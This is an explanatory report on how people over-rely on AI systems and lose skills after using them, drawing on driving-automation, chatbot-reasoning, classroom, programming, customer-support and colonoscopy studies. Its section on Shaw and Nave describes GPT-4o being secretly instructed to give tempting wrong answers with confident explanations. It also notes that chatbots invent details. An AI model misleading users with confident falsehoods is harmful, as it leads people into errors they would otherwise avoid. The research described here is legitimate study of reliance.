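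The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was distraction due to overreliance on the automation. It also blamed the system's failure to detect the Honda and said the Honda may have been in the lane because its driver was very drunk.

It is hard to see how the Ford's driver could have behaved as he did in an ordinary car. Someone who looks away from the road for five seconds at 75 mph travels about 550 feet, and without help they would probably drift out of their lane and get a fright. BlueCruise kept the car in the middle of the lane, so he had no such warning that he was looking away too much. However, people have always crashed while looking at maps, and the investigators could not rerun the journey without BlueCruise. A woman driving a car with no cruise control had swerved around the same Honda 5 to 15 seconds earlier, but one alert driver is too small a sample to show what difference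 BlueCruise made.

His experience with the car may have misled him too. It had done nearly 12,000 miles, though the report doesn't record how many of those were with BlueCruise, and he must have had few chances to learn how it handled a stopped car on a fast, almost empty motorway. The catering manager has the same problem with her leaflets, but the first mistake he discovered killed someone.

People are also more likely to miss a hazard when hazards are rare, even when they are looking. The NTSB cites an experiment in which Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed people very short clips of driving. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, people missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. A driver who expects an empty road and glances up for 0.4 seconds may therefore miss a hazard. If the same is true of other kinds of monitoring, people become less likely to catch a machine's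 remaining failures as it becomes more reliable, because they check less often and are more likely to miss a failure when they do check.

The camera meant to keep the driver's attention on the road had a similar weakness. A glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to restart its five-second timer, so it classed him as attentive throughout the last five seconds. A driver who gets used to such a system could easily take the lack of an alert to mean he is watching closely enough, which would be an error of omission about his own attention. The NTSB recommended that Ford change the system to add up short distractions over a longer period, as the European car-safety programme Euro NCAP already requires for its top ratings.

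## Reasoning with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

The students in Skitka's experiments could check a wrong prompt by looking at a gauge. Someone who asks a chatbot to solve a problem can often check the answer only by working it out themselves, which is the effort they hoped to save. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what people do in this position through three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, a trial being one person's attempt at one question. The researchers secretly decided when the chatbot would be wrong, and participants were free to ignore or overrule it.

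### A question with a tempting wrong answer

Each participant was given seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people stop to check their first thought. Gizmodo's *'Cognitive Surrender' Is a New and Useful Term* quotes one of the original questions: If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets?

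The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in five minutes and all 100 machines work at the same time. Most people first think of 100 minutes, because it fits the pattern of the numbers. Shaw and Nave used reworded questions because many people have seen the originals.

The chatbot was GPT-4o, which the researchers built into the questionnaire. For each question, a hidden instruction told the model to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, if the participant asked. The model added a short explanation in both cases. Someone who asked about the widgets might therefore read a confident argument that the answer was 100 minutes.

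Choosing at random which questions the chatbot gets wrong matters because it would otherwise make most of its mistakes on hard ones. If people then did badly on those questions, we couldn't tell whether the chatbot had misled them or the questions were too hard for them.

### How often people followed it

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Another 238 could use the assistant, and they answered 71.0% correctly when it was correct and 31.5% when it was faulty. Both figures include the nearly half of questions on which they never opened the chat. When people consulted a faulty assistant, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time.

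That last figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, and people working alone got 54% of the questions wrong. If the people who opened the chat would otherwise have done about as well as those working alone, they would have made about 54 mistakes in every 100 cases where they consulted a faulty assistant. They actually made at least 80, so the chatbot added roughly 26 mistakes, which is still a lot.

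The assistant also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those working alone. People who got more faulty answers were not significantly less confident. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because people with the assistant averaged about 51% when it was right about half the time, five points more than people working alone. But their confidence rose by about twice as much as their accuracy, and people working alone were already overconfident.

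### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question, and the rest had no time limit. Everyone answered one question, at a random point, without the assistant, and the time limit reduced accuracy on that question from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under time pressure, people who opened the chat at least twice scored 71.3% when the assistant was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

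The time limit made everyone less accurate, but it did not make them noticeably more reliant on the chatbot. People with the limit opened it on 49.9% of questions, compared with 53.9% for people without one, and followed its faulty answers about as often (72.3% and 74.6%).

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty chatbot answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed the chatbot's correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). The money and feedback therefore made people better at telling good answers from bad, which Raees and Papangelis call appropriate reliance. If people had only become more suspicious of the chatbot, they would have rejected more of its correct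 answers too.

The same people received the money and the feedback, so Shaw and Nave can't say which one helped. Feedback may well have mattered more, since it gave participants their best chance of discovering that the chatbot was unreliable. A person who copies an answer and immediately learns that it was wrong has a good reason to check the next one. People who received both still followed more than half of the faulty answers. Such feedback is rare outside an experiment, as it was for the catering manager who stopped rereading her leaflets.

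### Who followed the wrong answers

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its faulty answers. In the first experiment, someone who scored one standard deviation above average on a short trust questionnaire had about 3.5 times the average person's odds of following a faulty answer. Someone who scored that far above average on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, had about a quarter of the average person's odds. People who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chat less often and did better on the questions where it was faulty.

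In the second experiment, people who used the chatbot often and those who rarely used it had nearly identical intelligence scores and differed mainly in trust. It seems that more intelligent people consulted it about as readily as others but were better at spotting bad answers.

The result for trust calls for some caution because participants filled in the questionnaire after the task. Someone who had just relied on the chatbot for seven questions and felt it had gone well might have reported more trust as a result.

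### Surrender and offloading

Shaw and Nave observed people adopting an AI's answers as their own with minimal scrutiny, which they call cognitive surrender. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which the person keeps thinking about the task as a whole. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave's example of offloading is a calculator, which does the arithmetic while its user stays in charge of the reasoning. He says that people who surrender don't recognise that they have handed over the decision.

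To measure surrender and offloading, Shaw and Nave looked at the cases in which someone had consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer. They counted it as surrender if the person gave the chatbot's answer (73.2% of cases) and as offloading if the person rejected it and answered correctly (19.7%). In the other 7.1%, the person rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the question wrong.

These categories are based on what people answered, but surrender is supposed to be about how they thought. Suppose three people ask the chatbot about the widgets and all submit 100 minutes. One copies the answer without reading the explanation. Another works through the explanation and finds it convincing. The third had already settled on 100 and opened the chat only to confirm it. Shaw and Nave's method counts all three as surrendering, but only the first clearly did.

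Their measure of offloading is odder still. It counts people as having offloaded even if they ignore the chatbot's answer and solve the problem alone. And when the chatbot is right, the method can't classify anyone, because careful and careless people both submit the correct answer, five minutes.

Shaw and Nave report that time pressure increased surrender relative to offloading, even though people followed faulty answers about as often as they did without it. The larger change was among people who rejected the chatbot's answer. Fewer of them found the right one, and the share who rejected it and were still wrong rose to 13.8%. Some of these people may have run out of time rather than surrendered to the chatbot, since the researchers counted failing to answer within 30 seconds as a wrong answer.

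The experiments therefore show that people adopt many wrong answers they could have avoided, but not how many of them had stopped thinking. To find out, researchers need to know what people would have said without the advice. They usually have each person answer first, then see the advice and decide whether to change their answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this order. This order shows when someone gave up a right answer for a wrong one, which is the clearest sign of over-reliance. But it also makes people think before they see the advice, while many chatbot users ask the chatbot first. Shaw and Nave's design is harder to interpret but closer to ordinary use.

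Researchers can also watch how people work. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) studied 77 people as they took a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot whose replies had been seeded with plausible misinformation. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), people who over-relied on the chatbot tended to skip understanding the task and paste in whole paragraphs. Some hesitated over the misinformation but accepted it. Records like these could help distinguish someone who copied the widget answer from someone who was persuaded by it.

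### When access to the assistant pays

Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because a person may do best by deferring to a system that is usually right. This is a serious objection to treating their results as evidence of a failing. Everyone relies on sources they don't check, and a source can be worth using even if it sometimes misleads.

We can use the first experiment to estimate how often the assistant would have to be right for people to be better off with it. Let *r* be the chance that it is right. With the assistant, average accuracy in per cent is

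71.0 × *r* + 31.5 × (1 − *r*)

People working alone scored 45.8%. The two are equal when

*r* = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5 ≈ 0.36

So access to the assistant raises average accuracy if it is right more than about 36% of the time. This is our calculation, not Shaw and Nave's. It assumes people would consult and follow the assistant exactly as they did in the experiment, however often it was right.

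By this standard, using the assistant was reasonable. If it were right 95% of the time, people who behaved as they did in the experiment would score 69%, far better than they did alone. They would still be relying on it too little, because someone who copied every answer would score 95%. Most of the gap would come from the nearly half of questions on which they left the chat closed.

The third experiment shows that the break-even point depends on how well people do alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column gives the result of the same calculation for each group.

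| Group | Alone | Correct assistant | Faulty assistant | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | 36% |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 31% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 53% |

People given incentives and feedback did much better working alone than people given neither, and the assistant would have had to be right more than half the time to improve on that. Incentives and feedback also made people better at rejecting faulty answers, but these people still scored about 19 points lower with a faulty assistant than alone, a larger drop than in the other group. These figures are less precise than those from the first experiment because each participant answered only one question alone.

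An average also doesn't show which questions people get wrong. Shaw and Nave placed the faulty answers at random, but real systems tend to fail on unusual questions, and those may be the ones that matter most. The catering firm's translator might handle hundreds of polite letters perfectly and mistranslate a rare warning about voltage. The firm's average accuracy would go up even though its leaflets had become more dangerous. Colleagues who checked with the same model might not catch the mistake, because they would probably get the same wrong answer.

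The calculation also compares having the assistant with not having it, but people would do better than either by using it and catching its mistakes. Participants in the first experiment scored 71.0% when the assistant was right. If they had done as well as people working alone when it was wrong, they would have averaged about 58% instead of 51%. Nave says that a good AI system "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong", and the participants fell about seven points short of that standard. These figures don't include any effect on how well people later reason without the assistant.

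### Advice that is nearly always wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tried to rule out sensible deference by making the advice almost always wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of the questions wrong. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got most of them right.

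In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. When the researchers displayed the advice automatically, as search engines now do with AI summaries, the rate of declining fell from 35% to 1%. Among people with no money at stake, those without the AI got 27.5% of answers right and those with it got 9.2%, so the AI's advice must have led some people to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have been right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

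Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants didn't know that, and whether it is rational to defer depends on what a person could know at the time. Someone whose chatbot has answered hundreds of questions correctly has some reason to expect another correct answer. With nothing at stake, a wrong guess was also no worse for the participants than saying "I don't know". The experiment shows that deference can have bad results, but it doesn't show that deferring was unreasonable.

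The results are harder to explain away in the experiments with money. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it paid to answer only if they were more than 50% sure. In the first of these experiments, people with the AI declined to answer 2% of the questions and got 17% right. At those rates, they would have lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without the AI.

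Their average confidence was 73.5, so they were right to answer given what they believed. Their mistake was to treat a fluent reply about an obscure detail as strong evidence, although chatbots are well known for inventing such details. People did a little better with money at stake. They asked the AI for advice on 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for the others, and gave more right answers (17% against 10%). Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI had affected people's willingness to use their own judgement more than their ability to do so.

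*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a more useful standard, the "total evidence" account, which treats an AI's answer as one piece of evidence to weigh with everything else a person knows, not as a replacement for their own reasons. How far they should defer depends on what other evidence they have. A patient who can't read an X-ray has little evidence to weigh against the reading of a system with an excellent record, and should usually accept it. Someone who is told that the widgets take 100 minutes can check the answer in a few seconds by asking how long one machine needs to make one widget.

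Deferring to a chatbot is often reasonable as a general policy, but it can still be a mistake in a particular case. The people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment were better off with the assistant than without it, but many of them accepted an answer that a moment's thought could have corrected. People rejected twice as many faulty answers when they were given money and feedback. This suggests that some of the deference was a choice to save effort, which is reasonable when nothing depends on the answer.

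### Asking for an answer first

If people defer partly because they see the AI's answer before they have one of their own, one remedy is to make them answer first. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes this technique, called cognitive forcing. The user sees the same information as the system and has to predict the system's output before seeing it. If the two differ, the user has a reason to look again. But users then have to do much of the work the system was meant to save them.

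A lighter version asks people to think about one part of the output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people completed writing tasks with an AI that first drew up a plan for the text. Some had to respond to prompts about the plan before continuing. The prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. But participants thought a prompt that asked "what if" questions was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would have picked the less effective one.

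The catering manager could do something similar without new software. Before reading a translated leaflet, she could list every number and warning in the English original and then look for each one in the German. This would take her a couple of minutes, and she could do most of it even if her German were poor.

### Explanations and warnings

Explanations are a less reliable remedy. Warren and colleagues report that explanations helped people use AI advice more efficiently in some studies but increased over-reliance in others. These mixed results make sense because an explanation helps only if the reader checks it and checking it is easier than solving the problem. Every faulty answer in Shaw and Nave's experiments came with an explanation, and most people who read a faulty answer followed it.

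*Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that people rely less on a chatbot's answers when it expresses uncertainty in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."). This is an improvement only if the chatbot expresses doubt mainly where its answers are likely to be wrong. If it hedged equally on everything, people would rely less on its correct answers too.

General warnings have the same problem, because a warning that appears beside every answer gives the reader no reason to doubt any particular one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists a 2026 randomised trial titled "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail". In Skitka's experiments, adding the word "Verify" to every prompt had no effect either.

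Questions may help people catch a chatbot's errors better than warnings do. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which people got better at spotting flawed claims when questions made them reason about the chatbot's answer.

### Showing the evidence

A system can also show people the documents behind its answer. Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to judge an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims like those on the fact-checking site Snopes. Each verdict came with a score for how certain the system was and two documents it had used, which participants could click to open in the same window. Some participants also got a written explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty.

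Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed flawed. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied on the documents. But Shaw and Nave's results suggest that people who trust the AI more are the ones who most need to check.

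In a small pilot, people had enough time to read the documents themselves, so they hardly needed the AI and often ignored it. The researchers therefore set a five-minute limit for each claim and asked people whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, instead of asking whether the claim was true.

Links to outside sources are a weaker aid. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which listing sources with answers reduced over-reliance, although people clicked on any of them only 22–28% of the time. They suggest that the names of credible sources may have helped more than the contents. But the researchers in that experiment had vetted the sources. If a chatbot gave a wrong answer and listed a respectable source that didn't support it, people who trusted the name without checking the source would be more likely to accept the answer.

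Putting the evidence in the same window makes it easier to check, so it is worth checking more often. But Warren and colleagues' clearest result is about what people found useful, and the writing experiment showed that people can be wrong about which aid protects them.

No intervention has consistently made people's reliance on AI more appropriate. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found an improvement, five found that reliance became less appropriate, and six found no clear effect. Nearly all of the studies tested novices, so the results may not apply to people who have done a job for years.

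A firm would therefore do well to test any remedy on its own staff. Someone at the catering firm could put a wrong voltage into one translated leaflet in twenty, keep a list, and tell the manager the same afternoon which errors she had missed, before any leaflets went to the printer. She would then get prompt feedback, as Shaw and Nave's third group did, and the firm would learn how many mistakes she was missing.

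## Working alone after the assistant is removed

Shaw and Nave measured how well people reasoned while they could consult a chatbot. Researchers measure unaided performance by letting people work with an assistant, removing it, and then comparing them with people who never had it.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) describe three experiments, with 1,222 people in the United States, in which they took away participants' AI assistant. OpenAI owned the assistant, GPT-5, and the researchers decided when each participant would lose it. Participants could use it however they liked, or ignore it.

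### Fractions with GPT-5 and without it

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 and moving on to problems with several steps. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned some of them to have an assistant in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and participants did the last three problems alone. The control group did all 15 without help. Everyone saw the correct solution after a wrong answer, and anyone could skip a problem.

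People who had lost the assistant solved an average of 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. Pay did not depend on getting answers right, and wrong answers carried no penalty. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a sign that people had stopped trying, and they call the willingness to keep going "persistence".

The researchers point out a flaw in their comparison. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. In the control group, this removed people who were bad at fractions or weren't trying. In the AI group, such people could pass by copying answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule cut the control group from 163 people to 120, but the AI group only from 191 to 185.

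By our own rough calculation, the difference in dropout alone could account for the whole gap between the groups. The control group lost 26% of its members. At the same rate, the AI group would have lost about 50 people, but it lost only six, so about 44 likely dropouts were still there for the last three problems. In the worst case, those 44 solved none of the problems. The other 141 must then have solved about 75% to bring the group's average up to 57%, which would make them as good as the control group.

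### A fairer comparison

For the second experiment, Liu and colleagues recruited 667 people, first gave them three easy problems to solve without help, and excluded anyone who got all three wrong. Nobody had seen the assistant yet, so the rule applied equally to both groups, and they lost similar shares (11.7% with AI and 12.9% without). The control group also got a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the three easy problems and disappeared at the same point as the assistant.

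The effect was smaller this time. People who had used the assistant for 11 problems solved 71% of the last three, compared with 77% for the control group, or about one problem fewer for every five or six people. The difference in solving was statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the difference in skipping was not (p = 0.239). When Liu and colleagues analyzed only the people who had solved all three easy problems, the assistant group still solved fewer, at 78% compared with 85%.

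The third experiment tested reading comprehension. For each question, participants were given two short texts on a subject such as esports or asteroids and usually had to say how the author of one would respond to the other. The 201 participants answered one question alone, then five with or without the assistant, then three more alone. Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that quickly.

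| Results on the last three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Both differences in the reading experiment were significant, but it was the smallest of the three experiments, with 168 people left after exclusions. So there is fairly good evidence that people do worse after losing an assistant, but the evidence that they give up more easily comes mainly from one small experiment.

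### Answers, hints and people who ignored the assistant

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for answers did much worse than the control group, while people who asked for hints did about as well. Participants chose how to use the assistant, however, and Liu and colleagues warn that these differences are not necessarily causal. Someone who mainly wants to finish and get paid may ask for answers and later skip a hard problem for the same reason. The groups had similar scores on the three easy problems, but those scores are weak evidence of how much effort a person will make on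 harder ones ten minutes later.

The 37 people who ignored the assistant worked through the fractions alone, as the control group did, yet scored 12 points higher on the last three problems. The assistant can hardly have caused this, since they never consulted it, so they were probably more able or more diligent from the start. The gap between the control group and the people who asked for answers is also 12 points, so differences between people could be large enough to explain that too.

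*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people's later skill was more closely related to how much reasoning they had kept doing themselves than to how often they had asked the AI for help. This is only an association. To test whether hints are better than answers, researchers have to assign people to receive one or the other.

### A school trial with two kinds of chatbot

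*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in *PNAS* in 2025, describes a trial with high school students. It took place in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large school in Turkey, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised maths with an ordinary chatbot similar to ChatGPT, a second used a version designed as a tutor, and a third had only traditional resources such as the textbook. The tutor gave hints instead of answers, and teachers had contributed to it, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

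KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the textbook group, and those with the tutor solved 127% more. On a later exam without AI, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the tutor group scored about the same. These percentages are relative, so if the textbook group had averaged 60 marks, the ordinary chatbot group would have averaged about 50.

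A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought the textbook group was furthest behind. The tutor seems to have prevented the harm, but the extra correct answers in practice did not lead to better exam results.

Because Bastani and colleagues assigned the chatbots, differences in the students' characters can't easily explain the result, whereas they can in Liu and colleagues' comparison. The trial doesn't isolate the effect of hints, since the teachers' contributions may have improved the tutor in other ways. It does show that whoever sets up an assistant can affect how much its users learn. A school would have less control outside a trial, where a student tired of hints can open an ordinary chatbot in another window.

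### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested adults learning a skill they might need at work. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks using Trio. All of them could search the web, and half also had an assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

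People who used the assistant learned less on average. They scored 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who worked without it, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17, but large either way. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

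The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers without the assistant ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those who had it. Some errors came from misunderstanding Trio, and fixing them required learning material that the quiz covered. Shen and Tamkin think this is probably why the control group did better. If they are right, an assistant that helps beginners avoid errors also leaves them less able to find errors in the code it writes, which is a problem for employers who expect junior staff to check that code.

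Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked. The four who had the assistant write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it scored highest, at 86%. These groups are tiny, and people again chose how to work. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand did no better than those who pasted it in, which suggests that effort helps only when it involves thinking about the problem.

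The pilot studies also showed that it can be hard to get people to work without AI. In the first, 35% of the people told not to use it did so anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check for AI use. Liu and colleagues only asked participants not to use outside help, so some people in either group may have used it.

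None of the participants knew Trio before this study, so they had no knowledge of it to lose. They were like the catering firm's new recruit, who had never written a German letter alone.

### Support agents during outages

Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, contrasts the school trial with a workplace study suggesting that inexperienced employees kept what they had learned with an AI's help. That study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 customer support agents at a large software firm as the firm gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live chats. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. With the assistant, they resolved 15% more problems per hour, and the newest and least skilled agents gained the most.

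The assistant sometimes stopped working for a few minutes to a few hours. In September 2020, an engineer caused one outage by crashing the system with a load test. Agents had no control over these outages, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could use them to see how agents managed without the assistant.

When the assistant was down, agents got through chats faster than they had before the firm introduced it. They were much faster after three months of using it, but not after only one. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start improved, while those who had often ignored them did not. If agents had become quicker just from time in the job, both groups should have improved. However, agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and keen learners may have followed them more and also improved for other reasons.

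This evidence is weaker than Tsipursky's summary suggests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided the outage results by how long agents had used the assistant and how closely they followed it, but not by how experienced they were, so the results don't show that inexperienced employees in particular kept what they had learned. The results also measure how long a chat lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem, and a chat can be short because the customer gave up.

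The estimates are noisy too, and outages did not happen at random. Chats seemed to shorten even more during outages than when the assistant was working. Agents are unlikely to work faster without help, so the customers who wrote in during outages probably had different problems.

Still, there is no sign that using the assistant for months made agents slower without it. Tsipursky suggests that agents learned from feedback, because an agent who tries a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the exercise. He presents this as a hypothesis, since neither study tested it.

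What the AI replaced may matter as much. The school exercises existed only to give students practice, which they lost if they copied the answers. The support agents still talked to customers, and they got more practice than before because they handled more chats per hour. Their previous training was brief weekly coaching, in which managers often pointed out a weak performance figure without explaining how to improve it. The assistant's suggestions drew on the best agents' work, so a new agent could see good replies all day.

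Two other experiments found neither a large loss nor a large gain. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes one by Wiles and colleagues, in which management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4. Afterwards, without it, they knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), less educated participants who had used AI did modestly better on follow-up questions without it, and the researchers found no sign of harm. But those questions were about the task participants had just finished, so the results don't show whether they could have done a new task without AI.

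### What fifteen minutes can show

Liu and colleagues' experiments lasted about fifteen minutes. Because they assigned the assistant at random, the second and third experiments are good evidence that even a short session can make people do worse immediately afterwards. They tested people right away, so the experiments can't show how long the effect lasts, and they say they don't know whether it would last a few hours. Some of the effect may have come from annoyance at losing a useful tool halfway through a task.

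Researchers also can't estimate the effect of years of use by multiplying this result. If people lost six points in every session, as they did in the second experiment, they would solve nothing after about 13 sessions, or just over three hours with the assistant. The effect must level off somewhere, and a short experiment can't show where. Over several years, people might learn which tasks they need to practise, or stop practising altogether.

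Longer studies have weaker designs. *Verification Learning Theory* mentions a month-long study by Rani and colleagues in which people became less accurate at judging new claims without AI. The study had no comparison group, so accuracy may have fallen because the claims were harder or the participants more bored by the end.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It compared problems that students could easily hand to a chatbot with problems that were harder to hand over, and supervised work with unsupervised work. The researchers concluded that AI had reduced the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. The study was not randomised, but its result makes it less likely that the losses in the Turkish trial were specific to one school.

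An employer could run a better long-term test by giving an assistant to half of its new staff, chosen at random, and having everyone do one comparable task a month without it. After a year, the firm would know whether the two groups' unaided performance had diverged, and whether people who fell behind early had caught up.

### Lost ability, lost motivation or missed practice

A person may do worse after losing an assistant because they have lost an ability, no longer want to make the effort, or missed practice that other people got.

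Lost ability is the least likely explanation for Liu and colleagues' results, because adults who could multiply fractions at the start of a session are unlikely to have forgotten how by the end.

Missed practice probably explains much of the difference between the groups. In the second experiment, the control group had worked through 11 problems by the time the test began, while many people in the AI group had copied the answers. In both fraction experiments, the first test problem also repeated an earlier one, which people in the control group had either solved themselves or got wrong and then seen the solution. Missed practice also fits the results for the Turkish students and the programmers, who were learning something new.

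Liu and colleagues put more weight on motivation. They suggest that after getting answers in seconds, people expect tasks to take less time, so working alone feels harder than it used to. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they can do. Their main evidence is the skip rates, and they describe skipping as "independent of ability". That seems wrong, since someone who doesn't know how to divide fractions has a good reason to skip the problem.

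Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems as unsolved in the second experiment, so we can roughly estimate how much skipping contributed to the six-point gap between the groups. Among the problems people attempted, the AI group solved about 79% and the control group about 83%. Skipping therefore accounts for some of the gap, but less than half.

Motivation is a better explanation for the reading results. Answering five questions about esports, asteroids and crows teaches little that would help with a question about library fines. People who had used the assistant were also more likely to skip a question or answer it without reading the texts.

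Researchers could separate these explanations fairly easily. Paying people for each correct answer should shrink the gap if they have lost motivation, and having them do another dozen problems alone should close it if they have missed practice. Neither remedy would do much, at least in the short term, for someone who had lost the ability itself.

All three make working alone a worse alternative, and so can make a person more dependent on a system. Someone who can still do fractions but now finds them tedious depends more on the chatbot than before, despite having lost no skill. To find out whether people also lose skills, researchers would have to study those who had mastered a task before the AI arrived, such as experienced doctors.

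## Doctors' detection rates after routine AI use

Doctors who perform colonoscopies are a good group to study for lost skills, because many had decades of practice before AI arrived. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Removing them helps prevent the disease.

The adenoma detection rate, a common measure of a doctor's performance, is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer after the examination. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest this is because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. They are less sure that finding extra tiny adenomas with AI's help prevents cancer.

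### Who owned the tool and who relied on it

An AI detection tool analyses the camera's picture during the examination and marks possible growths on the screen. The doctor decides what each marked area is and whether to remove it. The World Endoscopy Organization's consensus statement *The Legal and Ethical Framework for AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2025) holds clinicians responsible for using such tools in line with clinical standards and the manufacturer's instructions.

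In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced the AI tool ENDO-AID at the end of 2021. Olympus makes the tool and presumably kept the rights to its software, though the study doesn't say whether the clinics bought, rented or borrowed it. The doctors could ignore the tool's marks but did not choose when it ran. The clinics were in a trial that switched it on or off automatically by date, so a doctor might rely on it one day and have to work without it the next.

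### A six-point fall in Poland

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues analysed 1,443 examinations these doctors did without AI, 795 in about the three months before the tool was introduced and 648 in the three months after. They excluded each clinic's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the tool. They also reported results for days when the tool was on.

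| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, tool off | 648 | 22.4% |
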